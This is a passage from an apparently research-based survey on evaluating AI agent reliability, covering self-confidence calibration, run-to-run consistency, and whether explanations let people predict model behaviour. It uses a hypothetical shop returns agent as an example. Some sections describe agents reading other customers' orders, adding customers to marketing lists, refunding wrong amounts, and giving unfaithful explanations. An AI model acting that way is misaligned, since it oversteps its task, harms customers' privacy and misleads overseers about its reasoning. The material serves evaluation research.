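Telling the estimating agent to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction only lowered the forecasts overall, by 0.11 on successes and 0.12 on failures. Fitting the original forecasts to the observed success rates reduced the calibration error to 0.01 without a second review. For the other two models, the forecasts fell more on failures than on successes, which suggests that the search found real problems, though the differences weren't significant. Even with the search, every model had a worse Brier score than it would have had by always forecasting its own success rate.

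In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked each model to estimate its own chance of success after every tool call, up to a limit of 70 calls. All ten models were overconfident. Only four discriminated significantly better after submitting their answer than after the first step, and models trained to reason at length did no better than the others. The Claude Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. Their confidence then slowly rose on tasks they went on to fail, and their AUROC fell below its starting value.

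In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, by contrast, the estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the run to 17% at three quarters, and they fell about as much on successful runs as on failed ones. The two studies differed in their models, tasks and questions. Kaddour and colleagues told an observer to look for signs of confusion in another agent's run, while Barkan and colleagues asked an agent about its own. A benchmark that compares agents should use the same question at the same point in the run.

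Overconfidence matters most when failure has serious consequences. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one, and chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. These were single-step programming tasks, not agent runs. The models mostly made sensible decisions given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After failing some tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more contracts, and its profits rose even though it became no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and roughly broke even.

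On the same terms, a returns agent that states 0.9 every time would accept all 40 requests and earn 25 − 15 = $10. If it stated each task's true success rate, it would decline task D and earn $18. If it stated half the true rate, no forecast would be above 0.5, so it would decline everything and earn nothing. Its AUROC would still be 0.91, but good discrimination doesn't help an agent that applies a fixed threshold to badly calibrated forecasts.

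Both studies used models from early 2026 or earlier, so newer models may do better. Barkan and colleagues note that the probability a model states may differ from whatever confidence guides its decisions, though in their experiments the stated probabilities predicted those decisions well.

A model's internal activity may contain information that is missing from its stated confidence. Mammen and colleagues tested three small open-weight coding models on 200 command-line tasks, 1,014 database queries and 971 Python problems, with up to ten turns each. They compared two methods that use internal activity with two that use only word probabilities. In all nine combinations of model and task type, one of the internal methods had the best AUROC and the best Brier score. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The better internal method's Brier score was 7% to 31% lower than that of a forecast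 that always gives the model's own success rate.

That is a modest but real improvement. However, the probe averages the internal activity over all the actions in a run, so these scores measure forecasts made after a run has finished. Mammen and colleagues suggest using the probe to stop an agent before it carries out an action, which would require a forecast based only on the run so far. They also trained and tested each probe on the same type of task, so the results don't show whether a probe trained on refunds would work on exchanges.

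### Telling tasks apart and telling runs apart

The returns agent's AUROC of 0.91 comes entirely from knowing which tasks are hard. Within task C, all ten forecasts are 0.5, so they don't distinguish the five runs that will succeed from the five that will fail. If the agent's first action reveals which runs will succeed, as in the earlier example, waiting for that action before forecasting raises the AUROC only from 0.91 to 0.97 but lowers the Brier score from 0.1075 to 0.045.

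Hathidara measures the two abilities separately. Between-task AUROC compares average confidence on different tasks, and within-task AUROC compares confidence on successful and failed attempts at the same task. In the main experiment, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model played ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores. At every step, it output an estimate of how likely it was to finish the task. Hathidara trained it to forecast the final outcome accurately, using a reward based mostly on the squared error of its forecasts.

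Much of the improvement from training came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds, as Hathidara points out. Across four versions of the reward, training reduced the calibration error over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful runs, so a constant forecast of 0.057 would also have had a Brier score of about 0.054.

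Discrimination also improved somewhat after training. The AUROC for all runs together, measured over the first three steps, rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, compared with a success rate of about 20% across all runs. Most of the gain came from recognizing earlier which tasks the agent would fail. Within-task AUROC did not improve significantly. It was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. In TextWorld, another text game, within-task AUROC improved over the first few steps but not over the whole run.

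An AUROC calculated from all steps together can also be misleading because failed runs tend to last longer. In recordings from three environments, a forecaster that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86. In two of the three environments, it did at least as well as the trained agent's confidence. A benchmark that collects forecasts during runs should therefore compare forecasts made at the same step and report the within-task figure separately.

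An evaluation must also decide how to combine the forecasts an agent makes during a run into one. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that standard calibration error is poorly suited to long tasks, because one bad step can ruin a run even if the agent was confident at every other step. It scores the last, average and lowest confidence in each run. If the returns agent states confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 over four steps, the three values are 0.9, 0.725 and 0.2, so the choice between them could determine whether the agent seems overconfident.

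### Forecasting success from outside

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for outside forecasters, which they call assessors. It covers single questions, not agent runs, though they propose extending it to agents. They collected the results of 41 language models on 11,383 exam-style questions and trained twelve assessors for each model, giving 492 model-assessor pairs. The assessors saw only the text of the question. Most did little better than chance, and a few had an AUROC near 0.7.

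PredictaBoard ranks each model together with its assessor, because a ranking based on the assessor alone would favour a model that always fails. The assessor rejects the questions with the lowest forecasts until the model's error rate on the rest is within a chosen limit. The score is the share of questions that remain. An assessor that forecasts the returns agent's true success rates would first reject task D, leaving 30 runs with 24 successes, and then task C, leaving 20 runs with 19 successes. It would score 75% if the shop tolerates errors in 20% of cases, and 50% if it tolerates 10% or 5%. An assessor that forecasts 0.625 for everything scores zero at all three limits, because its forecasts give no basis for rejecting one request before another.

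Lowering the permitted error rate from 20% to 10% sharply reduced the share of remaining questions for the real models and assessors. The ranking of the best model-assessor pairs also changed with the permitted error rate, so a leaderboard that uses only one rate might favour a pair that is wrong for many users. Scores were lower still when Pacchiardi and colleagues tested the assessors on a different set of questions from the one used to train them.

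Ge and colleagues forecast the success of actual agents, on four coding benchmarks. They adapt item response theory, a method that designers of school exams use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions. In its simplest form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

One forecasting method treats an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the language model and one for the software around it, so it can make forecasts for new combinations of a known model and known software. It predicts a new task's difficulty from the task description, the project's files, the reference solution and the tests that check the answer. On all four benchmarks, its forecasts for new tasks discriminated significantly better than using each agent's average success rate as the forecast.

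If the returns agent gets a new language model that raises its ability by 1, its forecast success rate rises from 0.9 to 0.96 on task B, from 0.5 to 0.73 on task C, and from 0.1 to 0.23 on task D. The formula assumes that the same tasks are hard for all agents, so it can't represent a model that is better at refunds and worse at exchanges. The shop also has no reference solution for a customer's request, so the full method is most useful to people who design benchmarks and want to know how hard a task is before they pay for agents to attempt it.

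### What a success forecast leaves out

All of these methods forecast only whether a run will succeed. Hathidara chose this target partly because a long task usually has many correct routes, so it is often unclear whether a single step was right. But even from a perfect forecast, the manager can't tell which route the agent will take.

The manager can forecast success on task A with certainty. In some runs, though, the agent might look up only the customer's order, and in others it might first read the orders of everyone with the same surname. Both kinds of run end in the correct refund, so no score in this section would distinguish them, but the shop may be breaking privacy law in the second. Rabanser and colleagues make the related point that an agent is harder to audit when it takes different actions each time it does the same task.

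## Measuring whether the agent behaves the same way twice

To find out whether the returns agent takes the same steps each time, the shop has to give it the same request several times and compare the runs. The runs may have the same outcome but differ in the agent's actions or in cost, so the shop needs separate measures for outcomes, actions and cost.

### Outcomes

Rabanser and colleagues calculate outcome consistency from p, the agent's success rate on each task:

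outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The table gives the returns agent's scores and two quantities discussed below.

| Task | Success rate p | (2p − 1)² | p(1 − p) | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
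| D | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.57 | 0.1075 | 0.51 |

An agent that succeeded in 62.5% of its runs on every task would have the same average success rate, but an outcome consistency of only 0.06.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the latest results, explains that the study's preprint used a faulty formula. The formula divided the sample variance of the outcomes by p(1 − p) and subtracted the ratio from 1. With K runs, the ratio is K/(K − 1) whenever the runs disagree, which is slightly more than 1, so the score was negative and the software replaced it with 0. The returns agent would have scored 0.25, because only task A would have scored above 0. The preprint's outcome-consistency figures are not comparable with the newer ones.

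The corrected formula still scores agents too high when they have had few runs, adding 4p(1 − p)/K to the true value on average. If the success rates in the table are the true ones, five runs of each task would give the returns agent an average score of 0.66 instead of 0.57. Princeton chose the formula to describe the observed runs rather than to estimate the true value, but anyone comparing agents with different numbers of runs should correct for this bias.

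An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so a shop may prefer a measure that counts only success, such as pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. Pass^2 can be estimated as the share of all pairs of runs in which both succeeded. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and on task B both runs succeeded in 36 of them, which gives 0.80. The average over the four tasks is 0.51. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and for two attempts it is 0.74. The gap between the two averages is the chance that the agent succeeds on one attempt and fails on the other.

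*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's success rate on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, was 60% for a single attempt, but it succeeded in all eight of eight attempts only 25% of the time. If its chance of success had been 60% on every task, that figure would have been only 1.7%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that on Toolathlon, another benchmark of tool use, 22.5% of model-task pairs produced both successes and failures.

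### The best forecast that consistency allows

Multiplying out the formula links it to forecasting:

(2p − 1)² = 4p² − 4p + 1 = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) is the best expected Brier score for a predictor who knows only the task. Averaged over tasks, this gives

best Brier score = (1 − outcome consistency)/4

For the returns agent, the score is (1 − 0.57)/4 = 0.1075, the same as that of the manager who knew each task's success rate. For the agent that succeeds in 62.5% of runs on every task, the score is 0.234, no better than the score from always forecasting the average.

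Outcome consistency therefore measures predictability only for someone who knows how often the agent has succeeded at that task and nothing about the particular run. Forecasts may be better if the forecaster sees the agent's first action, as in task C, and will usually be worse for a new kind of request, however consistent the agent is.

Repeated runs can also help identify which answers are likely to be right when nobody knows the correct ones. Mehta ran agents built on four models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. On questions where an agent used at most two different sequences of actions, it was right 82–87% of the time, compared with 41–65% where it used four or more. Much of this gap arose because agents vary more on hard questions. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy remained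 for three of the models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Agreement between runs was still a better warning of failure than the agent's own confidence. On 100 of the questions, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 for three models, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for the models' stated confidence. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, these models' accuracy rose from 74–82% to 87–88%, but this took three times as many runs and left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%. To use this check on the returns agent, the shop would have to run each request in a simulation first, because the agent can't pay a real refund three times.

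### Actions and costs

Suppose the returns agent handles task A differently in each of three runs. In run 1 it looks up the order, reads the policy and pays the refund. In run 2 it reads the policy before looking up the order. In run 3 it repeats the steps of run 1 but also searches the customer's other orders before reading the policy.

Rabanser and colleagues compare such runs in two ways. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each action occurs. If p and q are the shares of each action in the two runs, and m is the average of p and q, then

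divergence = ½ × the sum of p log₂(p/m) + ½ × the sum of q log₂(q/m)

The divergence is 0 if both runs contain the same actions in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no action in common. The edit distance compares the order of the actions. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Subtracting either measure from 1 gives a consistency score.

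| Runs | Frequency of actions | Order of actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The benchmark averages these scores over all pairs of runs and then over tasks. The paper's formula uses the divergence itself, but the formula in Princeton's documentation uses its square root, which lowers the score from 0.86 to 0.63. According to the documentation, the software compares only successful runs.

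Both scores ignore what the agent tells a tool to do, so a refund of $20 and a refund of $200 count as the same action. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) also compares the arguments, which are the values an agent passes to a tool, such as a name or a date. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, using simulated calendars, email and similar tools. The average similarity was 0.87 for the sequence of tools but 0.69 for the arguments. Agents were correct 90.2% of the time where the sequence similarity was at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% elsewhere. Argument consistency was not significantly linked to correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in the arguments is harmless, as when an agent searches for "alice" instead of "Alice".

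That conclusion doesn't carry over to work where the argument passed to a tool is itself the decision, such as the dose of a medicine. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, had two small open-weight models order tests and medicines in a simulated hospital record system, running each of 50 tasks five times. With fairly random word choice, Llama 3.1 8B placed orders in 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all of them. In 28 tasks, the code, dose or measured substance differed. In 26, the model placed an order in some runs and none in others. Yet all five runs failed the benchmark in 22 of the 43 tasks, so outcome consistency on those tasks would have been perfect.

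Bellibatlu and colleagues claim only that such differences exist and that the score can miss them, not that they are equally common elsewhere. The models were weak, passing between 18% and 31% of runs. With nearly deterministic word choice, Llama's orders differed between runs in 11 of the 21 tasks where it placed any. The researchers also note that the share of tasks with at least one difference can only grow as an agent gets more runs. They therefore also report the share of pairs of runs that differ, which is easier to compare across studies. That share was 78% for Llama with random word choice.

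The point at which two runs diverge may also matter. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to differences near the end of a run, because early ones may only reflect how the agent gathers information. In one test, the researchers shuffled the columns of a database. Runs of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5-mini differed mostly about a fifth of the way through, and the weighting raised their similarity score from 0.65 to 0.71. Runs of OpenHands with Kimi K2 differed about halfway through, and the weighting lowered their score from 0.43 to 0.38.

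But early differences can be harmful. Mehta argues that a wrong action near the start often commits an agent to a wrong answer. For the returns agent, reading the policy before the order makes no difference, but in the earlier task C example, every run where it answered the customer before opening the order record failed. A measure that gives each position a fixed weight would count these two differences equally, so the designer of a benchmark has to decide which actions matter in each kind of task.

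To measure how consistently an agent uses resources, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation of each resource by its average, take the mean of these ratios, and raise e to minus that mean. If the returns agent makes five tool calls on average with a standard deviation of one, and costs 4 cents on average with a standard deviation of 2 cents, the ratios are 0.2 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.35, so the agent's resource consistency is 0.70. According to the paper's appendix, the measure covers only successful runs, but Princeton's documentation includes failed runs too. An agent that gives up early when it fails would score as less consistent under the documented version.

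### Repeating the same mistake

Suppose the returns agent also adds the customer to a marketing list every time it runs task A. The refund is correct and the actions never vary, so the agent gets perfect consistency scores for outcomes and actions. A manager who has read the logs will expect the extra step, but one who knows only the request and the policy will not. Running the task again can't reveal the problem, because the scores compare the agent's runs with each other, not with what anyone expected or wanted. To find it, the shop needs forecasts from people who haven't seen the logs, or a list of actions the agent must not take.

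Consistent mistakes are common. In Mehta's experiment, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors came on questions where its repeated runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. Claude was more accurate and more consistent than Llama, but repeating runs would expose a smaller share of its errors. Taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points for any model. The grading somewhat exaggerates the problem, because about 30% of the consistent "errors" on the hardest questions were correct answers in another form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

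Changing the conditions can reveal weaknesses that don't show up when an agent repeats a task under the same conditions. When Raj and colleagues required OpenHands with Kimi K2 to call tools in XML format instead of the more common JSON, its accuracy fell to 0.1%. It wrote invalid XML, although the same calls succeeded in JSON. Raj and colleagues also offer a statistical test of whether an agent is perfectly consistent, but a single inconsistent result already shows that it isn't, so the size of the change is more informative.

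### The Princeton reliability study

The study by Rabanser and colleagues combines repetition with changed conditions. It divides reliability into four dimensions and twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, frequency of actions, order of actions, resource use | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed environment, rephrased instructions | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, up to 1 |
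| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent rates its confidence after the run |
| Safety | Share of tasks without violations, severity of violations | GPT-4o checks each run against a list of rules |

The researchers tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They took 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, dropping the other 24 because the tasks or their answers contained errors. Where the provider allowed it, they set the model to always choose the most likely next word. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers. Reasoning models ran on their providers' default settings, so differences in consistency between them and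 the other models may partly reflect the settings.

To test robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways that imitate real users, with typing errors and abbreviations. They also renamed data fields, changed date formats, and interrupted 20% of tool calls with simulated faults such as timeouts. If rephrased requests lowered the returns agent's success rate from 62.5% to 50%, its score would be 50/62.5, or 0.8. The score uses only total accuracy, so it could still be 1 if rephrasing made the agent fail at task A and succeed at task D.

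The overall score is the average of three dimensions. Consistency weights outcomes, actions and resources equally, robustness is the average of its three metrics, and predictability is 1 minus the Brier score. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide rare disasters.

The consistency results were mixed. On the tracker's leaderboard, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents usually chose similar kinds of actions in each run (0.77 to 0.90), but the order of those actions varied more (0.58 to 0.78). Resource use varied considerably, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can find more ways to solve a task.

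Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and changed environments, but the fault test may be too easy. In the paper's pseudocode, the software retries an interrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only 10.5% of interrupted calls (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 2% of all calls, would fail permanently. Rephrasing separated the models better, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Most of the recent models handled it well on τ-bench, where few sequences of actions are valid, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA.

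Predictability here means how well an agent's confidence reflects whether it succeeds. Recent models, especially Anthropic's, were better calibrated, though all the agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, selecting the runs in which an agent was most confident worked no better than selecting at random for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

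An agent can be bad at predicting its own success and still be easy for others to predict. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard succeeds 16.7% of the time, and its own confidence has a Brier score of 0.57. But its outcome consistency is 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15 agents. Someone who knew its success rate on each task could achieve a Brier score of about 0.06, even after correcting for the small number of runs.

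Recent models also broke fewer safety rules. The most common violations on τ-bench were financial, such as refunding the wrong amount. The combined safety score is calculated by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, then subtracting the result from 1. A high score can therefore hide the severe violations that the researchers wanted to keep visible. One agent on the leaderboard broke a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, but still scored 0.97.

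Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The newest models on the Princeton tracker (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) are clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8.

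They also found faults in their own GAIA set-up. Agents could find the correct answers in a file they were able to open or on public websites, and a missing software component made them fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. Either kind of fault can make an agent look more consistent than it is. The final results come from a corrected set-up.

### How much the overall score can show

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of unpublished papers, praises the study but questions the equal weights. A bank may care far more about harmful errors than about varying costs, while users of a research assistant may not. The reviewer also doubts whether two general-purpose benchmarks represent work in fields such as healthcare, and whether self-reported confidence and an AI judge are reliable enough to use.

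Another question in the review is whether the metrics are independent or count the same quality twice. On the leaderboard, the metrics appear to overlap with accuracy, which Rabanser and colleagues meant to exclude. Across the 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of 0.93 with the predictability score and 0.92 with the overall score. One cause is the Brier score. An agent that always states its average success rate as its confidence scores 0.95 for predictability if that rate is 95%, but only 0.75 if it is 50%.

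The finding that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy may still hold. On the leaderboard, an accuracy gain of ten percentage points goes with a reliability gain of only about 0.03, but this comparison depends on the scales. Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score and already lies between 0.84 and 0.99, so it has little room to rise. Results on individual measures, such as the lack of progress in discrimination on GAIA, are better evidence than the gap between the two trend lines.

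In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. Reliability might also stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, but they think unsupervised high-stakes work would require 99.9% to 99.999%. Finally, the slower progress could still be fast, since agents would be fully reliable within three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They expect it to flatten, because going from 99% to 99.9% may be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

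A higher consistency score is not always better. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be of little use, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one or get around an obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving action consistency out of the total where variety is valuable. In their blog post, they also suggest that agents could explore different strategies during development and then follow a fixed plan once deployed. The shop could require its returns agent to verify the customer's identity before every refund, but let it choose whether to read the policy or the order first.

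## Scoring explanations by the predictions they make possible

Repeated runs show how often the returns agent does something, but not what would make it do something else. A good explanation should help with that. The returns agent's claim that it refused a refund because the return period had ended failed this test, because it refused again after the shop changed the purchase date. Doshi-Velez and Kim described this way of judging explanations in 2017. Researchers call it counterfactual simulatability, and a counterfactual input is an altered version of an input the model has already answered. The test works as follows:

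1. The model answers an input and explains its answer.
2. The researchers write counterfactual inputs.
3. A predictor sees the original input, the model's answer and a counterfactual input, and forecasts the model's new answer.
4. The predictor forecasts again after also reading the explanation.
5. The model answers the counterfactual inputs, and the researchers compare both sets of forecasts with its answers.

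The predictor has to forecast what the model will do, including its mistakes. The researchers use new inputs because an explanation of the original answer often reveals that answer.

Suppose a predictor forecasts the returns agent's decisions on 100 altered requests, and gets 70 right without the explanations and 79 right with them. The gain is 9 percentage points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

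share of errors removed = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In this example, the explanations remove 0.09/0.30 = 30% of the predictor's errors. The same 9-point gain would remove 90% of the errors of a predictor that started at 90% accuracy. The formula has the same form as skill, with the predictor's own forecasts without the explanations as the baseline. It is negative if the explanations make the forecasts worse overall.

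Explanations can improve forecasts overall and still make some of them worse. Here, they might have corrected 14 forecasts and made 5 correct ones wrong. If explanations made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 6% of the time, so 100 inputs are too few to be sure that these explanations help.

### How much an explanation covers, and how often it is right

An explanation can apply to many situations or to very few. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, therefore use two scores. They count only the counterfactual inputs for which the explanation implies an answer. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the explanation implies that it will say the same of penguins, but it implies nothing about bats. The scores are:

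precision = the share of these inputs on which the model answers as the explanation implies

generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of these inputs

Suppose the returns agent explains that it refunds unopened items, and a language model writes ten altered requests. The explanation implies an answer to eight of them, and the agent gives that answer in six of the eight, so the precision is 75%. If the eight requests share 40% of their words on average, the generality is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The explanation "I refund unopened kettles" might have 100% precision, but its generality would be close to zero because the requests it covers would be nearly identical.

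Chen and colleagues tested explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, and on choices between two replies to a user. Language models wrote the counterfactual inputs, and three paid annotators judged what each explanation implied. Precision was only about 80%, where guessing would score 50%. For example, GPT-4 said a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then said pork belly would not be hard to find. Reasoning written before the answer was not much more precise than explanations written after it. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found an explanation, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more accurate.

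The measure can detect bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%. But they did not ask annotators for forecasts without the explanation, so the 80% includes whatever an annotator could have worked out from the model's first answer alone.

### From no benefit to a modest one

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) compares several kinds of explanation with a control that has none. The benchmark asks yes-or-no questions on twelve topics, such as hiring decisions, harmful requests and power seeking. Each topic has 15 templates, which are short scenarios with five blanks and 15 possible phrases for each blank. The test questions include phrases that never appear in the training questions, so a predictor can't do well just by copying the model's answers to similar questions. The benchmark also avoids questions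 with an objectively correct answer, because anyone who knows calculus, for example, can predict a competent model's answers to calculus questions without knowing how the model works.

The predictor was GPT-4. For each test question it saw the ten most similar training questions, with the model's probability of answering "yes" and an explanation for each. It saw no explanation for the test question itself. Mills and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation:

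- a similar question that the model answered differently
- the model's own step-by-step reasons
- a list of the words to which the model paid most attention
- a list of the words that most affected the output according to integrated gradients, a mathematical method for assigning influence to parts of an input

None of the explanations reliably improved the forecasts. Error here is how far a forecast's expected log score fell short of the best possible, so zero is perfect. Without explanations, the average error was 0.10 for a model with three billion parameters and 0.08 for one with seven billion. With explanations, it was between 0.08 and 0.10. On questions about situational awareness, the larger model's own reasons raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27.

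GPT-4 was able to use a good explanation. When Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula, a vague but accurate description of the formula reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. Ten people who forecast a sample of the questions didn't benefit overall from the models' explanations either, although some explanations helped them with hiring decisions. But these models were small, and larger ones might explain themselves better.

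Mayne and colleagues got more encouraging results with 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned seven sets of records into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. Each counterfactual input was another record that differed in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Five language models made the forecasts for 7,000 pairs of records. The explanations raised the forecasts' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model explained, and removed 11% to 37% of the errors.

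Even perfect explanations would not have removed all the errors, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations removed 36% of the errors, while a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have removed 78%.

All five predictors made wrong forecasts after 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, a car could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where they removed 6% of the errors, and most with predicting diabetes, where they removed 43%.

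Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, that had given the same answer. The replacements removed 28% to 33% of the errors, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The researchers see the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the replacements kept about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it seems to come from describing a sensible way to reach the answer, which doesn't require access to the model being explained.

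### People gained more confidence than accuracy

The manager of the returns agent is a person, and people may use explanations differently than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to forecast GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 5% fewer errors. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

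Accuracy rose by about 14 correct forecasts out of 700, which could be chance, and some of the gain may come from having a second try. Confidence rose much more, which could be dangerous if it leads a manager to check fewer cases.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest that they forecast best when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. But one explanation, which compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, led a volunteer to conclude wrongly that the model would call police work dangerous. The volunteer had forecast the answer correctly before reading the explanation.

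Hong and Roth altered each question in seven ways. Language models wrote three of the versions, and the other four changed an assumption, a key word or a quantifier such as "all", or added relevant facts. Without explanations, the volunteers' accuracy ranged from 36% for changed assumptions to 82% for changed quantifiers. Explanations changed accuracy by between -2 points, for questions written by GPT-3.5, and +6 points, for questions with added facts.

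Two language models made the same kind of forecast, and their accuracy rose much more, by about 30 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger. These figures probably overstate how much the explanations helped, because the models could decline to guess. On one kind of question, the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%. This is worse than chance, which suggests that declining counted as an error. If so, part of the gain came from guessing more often. The models' forecasts also matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. In the earlier study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with the human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, but Hong and Roth's result shows that researchers can't assume such agreement.

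### The form of the explanation

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares highlights with written reasons by turning both into sentences and giving them to the same predictor, GPT-5-mini. Three small open-weight models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini had to forecast each model's exact answer to another question about the same passage. Hong and Roth found the most influential parts of a passage by changing it and observing how the model's answer changed. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

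| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and key words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A whole sentence helped far more than a single word, which gives the predictor little information without its context. Rewording the highlighted text more fluently helped no more than quoting the sentence in a plain template.

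The large gains from chains of thought come partly from what they reveal about the passage rather than about the model. Llama's chains of thought raised the accuracy of forecasts about the other two models by 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters of the gain for Llama itself. In the successful forecast that Hong and Roth print as an example, the chain of thought discusses the name in the follow-up question, so some of the reasoning may have given the answer away.

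Explanations can also come from a model's internal activity. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests three tools that produce such explanations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. A natural-language autoencoder describes the activity in sentences, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it down into features with short labels.

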